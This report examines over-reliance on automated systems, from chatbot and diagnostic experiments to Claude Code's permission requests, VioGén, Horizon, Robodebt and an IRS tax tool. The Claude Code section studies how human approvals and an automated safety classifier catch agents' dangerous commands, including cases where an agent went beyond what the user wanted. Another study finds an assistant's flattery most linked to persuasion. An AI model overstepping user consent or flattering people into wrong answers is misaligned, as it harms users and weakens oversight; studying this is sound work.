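Most of the machines in the earlier experiments gave a number, a label or an alarm. A chatbot writes a paragraph, and it gives reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. It also answers questions on almost any subject, so someone who learns how reliable it is at one task still doesn't know how reliable it is at another. People usually choose when to consult it, whereas the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver sent positions to the map whether or not the officers asked. AI agents are models that can also act, by running commands and using other software.

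Any of these differences could change how much people rely on a machine. Most experiments on them date from 2026, and in most of those, researchers deliberately made the chatbot give wrong answers.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) registered their hypotheses and then ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

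Participants with access to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. The first experiment, with 359 people, had these results:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
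| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. After opening it, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot also reported more confidence in their answers (77%, versus 65% for those without it).

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but they could only affect the 53% of puzzles on which people opened the chat. Dividing 14.3 by 0.53 gives 27, so in roughly 27 of every 100 chats with a wrong answer, the person got the puzzle wrong because of the chatbot. In most of the others, the person would probably have been wrong without it.

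Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking. Across the three experiments, people gave the chatbot's answer in 73% of the chats where it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave counted these cases as surrender. This measure does not show how much scrutiny anyone applied, because a person who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing is counted the same as one who copied the answer.

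Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Their results support this. If the chatbot was right on exactly half the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51% of them, even though they had no warning that it was so unreliable. People without it solved 46%. The better argument that people over-relied on the chatbot is that such puzzles are easy to check. Someone who reads that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and get $1.20 instead of the $1.10 stated in the puzzle.

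People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, though, so using the chatbot may have affected the ratings. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle made people less accurate, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with no limit (72% against 75%). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and followed slightly more of its right ones, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. The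 experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants got both or neither.

Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A chatbot can also affect whether people answer a question at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. Few online texts mention these details, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly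 always made up an answer.

When people could consult the AI, they almost stopped declining to answer questions. In one experiment, they declined 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it. Across all the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it only 9.2%. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

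Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone who remembers nothing about a film, and loses nothing by being wrong, may as well give the AI's answer. The drop in correct answers is harder to excuse, because on about 18 in every 100 questions, people who would have been right without the AI were wrong with it. Some of them must have given up a correct memory or a good guess.

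Three of the experiments also tested what happened when mistakes cost money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the first of these experiments, people with money at stake gave these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average loss over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
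| Without AI | 33% | 46% | 21% | 8 cents |
| With AI | 17% | 81% | 2% | 38 cents |

The stakes did help people who had access to the AI. They consulted it slightly less (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no reliable sign of the weakening in any of the three experiments. When they reminded people of the stakes at every question, declining rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

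In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as some search engines put an AI summary above the results. The effect was just as large, so it does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no advice and 1% when they had it.

### Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

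In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues studied what people learn from repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much participants relied on it.

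When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. People's reliance was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

The assistant's reasons did little to help people judge its answers. Arguments for the truth were more persuasive than arguments for a falsehood only when people had been very confident at the start. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The questions were hard. Each had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. Many participants therefore probably knew too little to rebut a bad argument.

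A conversation with a chatbot persuaded people more than a bare statement of the answer. This comparison is the closest these studies come to testing whether fluent language increases over-reliance, an idea Sánchez calls plausible but found no direct test of. It does not isolate fluency, because a chatbot can also answer objections during a conversation.

Jones and colleagues also found that AI advisers persuaded people more often than human advisers (83% versus 65%). The human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages, so the AI may simply have argued better. Klingbeil and colleagues found no such difference in their simplified game.

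People without feedback can also come to rely less on good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they could not adjust their reliance to the results. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own opinion. The decline was smaller when the AI stayed silent on some decisions.

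### Physicians with a language model

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

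The trial shows that a chatbot can mislead physicians even when they are free to ignore it. Because the comparison group received correct suggestions, which may explain part of the gap between the groups, the trial does not show that the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model and found that it made almost no difference to their scores. The median was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained little of what it could have offered. They may not have asked it the right questions, or they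 may have rejected good answers, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study did.

The two trials' findings are compatible, because a physician can ignore a model's good advice on one case and follow its bad advice on another. Neither trial compared groups given correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, which would have let researchers measure both errors at once.

Seeing a model's reasoning may not help physicians much. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model gave a biased response about a rare blood disease, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The physicians tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor, so some seem to have doubted them. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the odds ratio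 ran from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

### Approving what an agent does

A person who supervises an agent often has to approve its actions one at a time. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue". By August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the figure was 97%.

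A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they look at plans more closely. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, such as the choice of method. Clearer evidence of fatigue is that about 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval requests or told the agent to stop asking about certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

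Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that approving it had no effect. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

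Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. In these conditions, requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. Its "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with the classifier, which lets the agent work longer without interruption, and the company reports that business users who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment's design probably also made people look worse. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not protecting their own files. A developer who was might well be more careful, but to match the classifier they would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

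Fatigue may not explain the whole decline from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests before seeing it may have been quicker to click from the start.

The published results also leave out how often the testers refused safe commands, so they don't show how well the testers distinguished safe commands from dangerous ones. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests, nearly all of which are presumably safe. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

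The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic said then that the classifier could not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

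Anthropic's evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What happens as AI gets more accurate?

A more accurate system gives people better reason to follow it when they disagree with it. Suppose a person and a system each answer questions that have two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. If the person is right with probability h and the system with probability s, then

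**P(system right | they disagree) = s(1 − h) ÷ [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]**

For someone who is right 80% of the time, 1,000 questions would produce these disagreements:

| System's accuracy | Disagreements | System right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 380 | 140 | 240 |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 99% | 206 | 198 | 8 |

A person using the least accurate system should usually keep their own answer when the two disagree. The most accurate system is right in 96% of disagreements, so someone with no other information should defer to it every time, even though they would then catch none of its ten errors. If they investigated every disagreement instead, they would have to check 206 cases to find eight errors. They would miss the other two because they had made the same mistake as the system.

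The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to notice, because developers can most easily fix the mistakes that people spot and report. In a small example from Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often answered the others correctly. Someone who had checked those other answers would have had good reason to believe the wrong one too.

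When a system becomes more accurate, people can catch a smaller share of its errors and still accept fewer of them. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a person who used to catch 80 of the 100 errors in every 1,000 answers and now catches none will accept 10 errors instead of 20. The person would be worse off only if they had previously caught more than 90, or if the remaining errors did much more damage. The total can also rise if people respond to the improvement by giving the system more work. At ten times the volume, the same person would accept 100 errors, although each answer would be more reliable than before.

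None of the experiments with chatbots tests this directly. Most of the chatbots were wrong far more than 1% of the time, and the AI in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment gave no unsound advice for people to catch. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody knows whether an AI that was usually right would reduce how often people say "I don't know" by as much. The rise in the approval rate for Claude Code's requests, from 93% to 97%, does not settle the question either, because the agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or both.

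Better agents would also give their supervisors less practice at catching errors. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reviews 100 commands a day and stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop one about every 74 working days. If the agent improves to one dangerous command in 10,000, the developer will stop one roughly every three years.

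## Do officials question a machine's finding that someone broke the rules?

When an official approves a wrong finding, the harm usually falls on somebody else, whereas a developer who approves a dangerous command puts their own files at risk. For example, a benefits agency's software may report that a claimant owes money, an accounting system may show a branch short of cash, or a risk model may mark someone as dangerous or likely to commit fraud. An official then decides whether to demand the money, prosecute or investigate. The system is a decision aid as long as the official considers the individual case. If nobody does, the finding becomes an automated compliance decision, regardless of the written procedure.

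### Experiments in the Netherlands

The largest experiments on this question found no sign that officials defer to an algorithm more than to a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants. In a hypothetical case, participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

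| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, from either source |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the pattern in the second study selective adherence: people accept advice when it confirms what they already believe about a group. If an agency relies on a person to catch a biased algorithm's errors, that person may let through the outputs that most need checking.

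The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, since no group of civil servants took part before the scandal. Selective adherence may also be weaker among civil servants in general, or the second study's result may have been a fluke.

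In the comparison of algorithms and experts, the label made no detectable difference to how much weight people gave the advice, but they could have followed both sources too readily. The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike an official who has a target for debts recovered or a supervisor who asks about every override.

### What a low override rate shows

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software produces a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study.

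The 95%, like the high approval rate for Claude Code's requests, does not show how carefully anyone checked. Suppose the software sets the risk too low in 50 of 1,000 cases. Officers at one station raise the risk level in exactly those 50, while officers at another raise it in 50 cases picked at random and so correct only two or three of the mistakes. Both stations still accept the software's rating in 95% of cases.

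Officers may leave a score unchanged because they have judged the case themselves and agree, or because they lack time, trust the software or fear blame. They may also have already influenced the score, since they enter the answers used to calculate it.

Some evidence suggests that workload and experience affect whether officers question VioGén's score. The AI Incident Database reproduces Eticas' finding that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. If they were correcting only clear mistakes, their workload should make little difference. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust its result. He sees this as an advantage because he thinks the tool reduces the bias in officers' own judgements.

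Outsiders can't settle the question without the records. Spain's interior ministry refused Eticas access to its databases, then dismissed Eticas's audit because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The criticism of the sample is fair, but the ministry has the records and could answer the question itself. As of August 2024, it had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

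Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. Jędrzej Niklas reported in 2019 that the clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction or thought the software was objective. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and an agency would need a different remedy for each.

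Officials can also override a machine when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-protection hotline in the United States, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This is better evidence than an override rate, because it shows whether people overrode the right cases. The errors also occurred in real use and were not planted by researchers. But the staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, while many officials see little except what the system shows them.

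### Horizon and the missing money

The British Post Office's Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of thousands of branches from around 2000. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as their own businesses, had to count their cash and stock and compare the totals with Horizon's. If Horizon's totals were higher, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster liable for the shortfall.

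Faults in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In the 2015 Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish branch, a screen failed to clear after a clerk recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The clerk pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 more than the branch had received.

A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could pay it, dispute it, or open the next day by signing accounts that hid it, which risked a charge of false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it investigated the losses it claimed to have suffered and decided whether to charge someone. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions linked to Horizon. The welfare department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support,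 according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

A shortfall reported by a very reliable accounting system can still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose 11,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software wrongly shows a large shortfall once in 10,000 balances. That produces about 13 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 20, software errors account for about 40% of large shortfalls.

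Some defendants argued in court that the software was at fault. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, described one such case in a debate published in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*. June Tooby, who had used an earlier Post Office program called Capture, defended herself and told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong. Lord Beamish said the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

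### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder to challenge computer evidence. Between 1984 and 1999, the party relying on such evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, as Baroness Chakrabarti recounts in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts have since applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption saves time, because nobody has to call an engineer to prove that a till or a telephone works.

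Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant in principle needs little evidence to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But that evidence is hard to get. Sub-postmasters had to find the fault in the system, though they had the least access to it. They could show that money seemed to be missing for no reason, but the records that might explain it belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

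The presumption was probably not the main cause of the convictions. *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Justice has pointed out that they came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The old rule might not have prevented them either, because it was easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective's evidence was enough to prove that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could have called a witness from Fujitsu to vouch for Horizon, as it did in some trials anyway.

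In May 2022 a minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). But in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A year later the government had still not announced a reform, so a cross-party group in the House of Lords proposed one.

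The group first tried to bring back the 1984 requirement. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But criminal courts see text messages, emails and printouts from official databases every day, she said, and could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. She saw a stronger case for changing the rule where a conviction rests only or mainly on a computer's evidence.

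In March 2026 the group proposed a narrower amendment that would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said those countries' criminal courts still function. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to act through court rules and prosecutors' guidance instead. The bill became law on 8 May 2026.

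The presumption therefore appears to remain in force, and court rules may not be able to remove it. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, agreed that it had no power to decide when expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) lists no item on computer evidence, but the same reasoning could apply there. Rules could still require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults early. That would partly answer Baroness Kidron's question to the minister in March about how defendants can argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament).

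### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong even though its software calculated what it was designed to calculate. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match, it asked the recipient to explain. When the recipient didn't reply or could not produce old payslips, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the year, used that to work out the benefit the person should have received, and treated anything paid above that amount as a debt.

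Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

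Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the scheme used it far more widely and removed much of the human checking. Compliance staff had often asked employers for records, but under Robodebt recipients had to supply the proof themselves by finding payslips that could be several years old. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

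Debts calculated from averaged income were legally flawed because, under Australian law, a person owes a welfare debt only if they received more than they were entitled to, and an average does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose supposed debt had been calculated this way.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention this, and the Commission found that Cabinet had been misled. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaged income did not prove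 a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. A law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice in 2018, and officials never asked for a final version.

Some junior officials did question the machine. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had looked at the cases and seen what was wrong with them. In 2017 she warned her superiors that the scheme was claiming money people did not owe, but she had no power to stop it.

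### Misplaced trust, self-interest and knowing disregard

It is tempting to describe both scandals as over-reliance on computers. That fits some of the people involved much better than others.

| Who | What they relied on | What they knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Post Office investigators | The software, and Fujitsu's assurances about it | Other branches had reported unexplained shortfalls |
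| Judges and juries | The presumption, and the prosecutor's duty to disclose problems | They seldom saw records of faults |
| Senior Post Office staff | The institution's claim that Horizon was sound | Some knew that it could make errors, and others should have |
| Welfare recipients who paid | The government to have got its sums right | Many no longer had their payslips |
| Australian ministers | Their departments' assurance that the scheme was lawful | They could have asked to see the legal advice |
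| Senior Australian officials | Averaging, as a way to find the savings | Their own lawyers had advised against it |

A juror who convicted a sub-postmaster in 2005 probably trusted the computer, though much of that trust was in the Post Office, a respected institution that vouched for it. Trust doesn't explain the actions of people who had been told about the faults. The public inquiry into Horizon, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, concluded in its first volume of findings (2025) that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original version of the system could make errors. For practical purposes, though, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

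The dates help show whether the Post Office trusted its software or disregarded evidence against it. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Anyone who read that advice had a specific reason to doubt earlier convictions. The Post Office did not disclose it to those convicted until 2020. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions an affront to the court's conscience. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, blames "management in denial" as well as the unreliable software. Denial falls between trust and disregard, because a manager may avoid finding out something that would be damaging to know.

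An institution can have good financial reasons not to check a machine's findings. Suppose 5% of an agency's debt notices are wrong, each wrong notice costs the recipient $5,000, and a check costs $20 and catches 60% of the errors. If checks never overturn correct notices, each check prevents an average of $150 of harm. But if the agency bears only a tenth of that harm, through appeals and complaints, each check saves it an average of $15 and costs it $20. The agency therefore loses money by checking, even if everyone who works there knows exactly how reliable the software is.

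Training officials to be more sceptical could help an investigator who believes what the screen shows, but it would have done little for Taylor, who was already sceptical, or for superiors who had legal advice and left it in draft. They needed a reason to act on what they knew, such as a duty to publish the advice or a court that would look at it.

### Can an official lawfully always follow the system?

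Public law limits how far officials may defer to a machine, even an accurate one. When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, that official has to make it. Lawyers say an authority must not "fetter its discretion", meaning it must not commit in advance to deciding every case the same way or let somebody else dictate the answer.

The English courts worked out both parts of the rule long before AI. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords held that a ministry could have a policy on grants as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig for gravel on good farmland if the agriculture minister objected. A court quashed a refusal because the housing minister had in effect handed the decision to a colleague. An official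 who upholds every finding a system makes is in much the same position as the housing minister, because the software in effect makes the decision.

The rule against fettering discretion allows officials to give a system's output great weight, and even to agree with it in nearly every case, provided they would depart from it for a good reason. A 95% acceptance rate therefore does not prove that their discretion is fettered. An instruction never to override the system might prove it, as might a workload that leaves a few seconds for each case.

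An official with legal discretion can't follow an instruction to accept every output from a system, even if the official overturns so many correct decisions that following it would reduce mistakes. The law accepts some loss of accuracy so that a person can consider arguments the system's designers didn't think of. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such arguments arise and whether the official has time to listen to them.

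Legislatures can give the decision to the machine. Australian social security law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats the results as the department head's own. That did not make Robodebt lawful, because its main defect was a lack of evidence rather than a fettered discretion. Whether someone owes a debt is a question of fact, and neither a person nor a computer has the power to find a debt without evidence. Officials exercise discretion afterwards, when they decide whether to waive the debt, allow time to pay or prosecute.

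Without such a law, a court may find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. The tax office later said that nobody had decided to cancel it. The taxpayer had relied on the letter, but he lost because two of the three judges held that a decision required someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process. A requirement for human thought can therefore protect an agency, as well as citizens, from the agency's software.

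It is hard to prove that an official accepted a machine's finding without thinking about it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. A court can't observe awareness, but it can look at records. Suppose independent audits show that 2% of a system's findings are wrong, and an official has signed 5,000 of them without changing any. About 100 of those would be wrong. If the official had a 10% chance of noticing each error, the chance of missing all 100 would be less than one in 30,000. A court could reasonably infer that the official signed the findings without reviewing them.

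## Will people accept a machine that decides for them what the rules allow?

Officials who review a machine's findings are supposed to question them, but the people affected by those findings have no such duty. They include taxpayers who ask a government website whether an expense is deductible, drivers whose cars beep above the speed limit, and customers whose bank's software blocks a payment. Most of them probably go along with the system, but that alone does not show what they think of it.

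### Three kinds of acceptance

Suppose a bank's software blocks a $50 payment to someone abroad. One customer accepts the block because she believes it is correct. Another is sure it is a mistake but thinks it is legitimate, because banks have to screen payments somehow. A third thinks the software is wrong and should not be making the decision, but an appeal would take three hours. If he values his time at $20 an hour, he would spend $60 worth of time to recover $50, so he gives up even though he is certain to win.

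None of the three customers complains to the bank, but different things would change their minds. The first would object if there were evidence of an error, the second might object if the procedure were unfair, and the third would object if appealing took only five minutes.

### Tax answers that are simpler than the law

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has offered the public an Interactive Tax Assistant since 2010. It asks a fixed series of questions and then displays an answer, for example that an expense is not deductible. IRS officials told the legal scholars Blank and Osofsky (2023) that it gets more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year. In *Automated Agencies*, the two scholars report that it was accurate on simple matters like filing deadlines, but that its answers to harder questions sometimes departed from the law, either for or against the taxpayer. They attribute this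 to "simplexity", the practice of presenting complex law as if it were simple without changing the law itself.

In one example, a car salesman asks whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool answers yes, although the IRS has often challenged such deductions and courts have decided both ways. In another, the parents of a competitive swimmer ask about her university scholarship. The tool asks how much of it is payment for required services. Because she must take part in swim meets and fundraising, they choose "All", and the tool tells them the scholarship is taxable. That may be wrong, because under a 1977 IRS ruling an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student can't compete. The tool never asks about this.

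Neither answer binds the IRS. If the salesman claims the deduction and an auditor rejects it, he owes the tax with interest and possibly a penalty. The swimmer's family may never learn that they paid too much. If they find out too late to amend the return, their reliance on the tool will not extend the deadline, according to *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025).

Users have little reason to suspect either error, partly because the tool's questions sound like ordinary English. Cauble points out that the tool asks whether an expense relates to a "trade or business" that is "already established", phrases whose legal meaning courts have argued over. A user can answer in good faith and still be wrong, without noticing that the question was a legal one.

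Cauble also tested whether people understand the law the same way after using the tool as after reading the IRS's written guidance. The participants, who were not tax experts, considered a man with breathing difficulties who leaves a smoke-filled city on his doctor's advice. Of the 176 people who read the IRS publication, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the cost of the trip, compared with 53% of the 174 who went through the tool's questions. The publication warns that a trip for general health doesn't count even if a doctor recommends it, but the tool shows that warning only to users who have given a particular answer to an earlier question. The format therefore affected what people believed the law to be, although it is unclear which group was misled because the law on such trips is uncertain. The two formats also led to different conclusions in the other three cases Cauble tried.

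Using the tool can still make sense, because the alternatives may be worse. Blank and Osofsky cite a report from early 2022 that callers to the IRS had a one in nine chance of getting through. Paid help doesn't guarantee a correct return. Cauble cites a study of 1999 tax returns that claimed a credit for low earners. The IRS adjusted the credit on 51% of self-prepared returns and 45% of those prepared by accountants and lawyers.

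Some agencies treat the number of visits as a measure of success, though it is weak evidence of whether users get the right answer. Officials from several agencies told Blank and Osofsky that they kept answers short because, as one put it, "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". The agencies mostly evaluated whether their tools were easy to use and paid less attention to whether the answers matched the law.

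### Cars that enforce the speed limit

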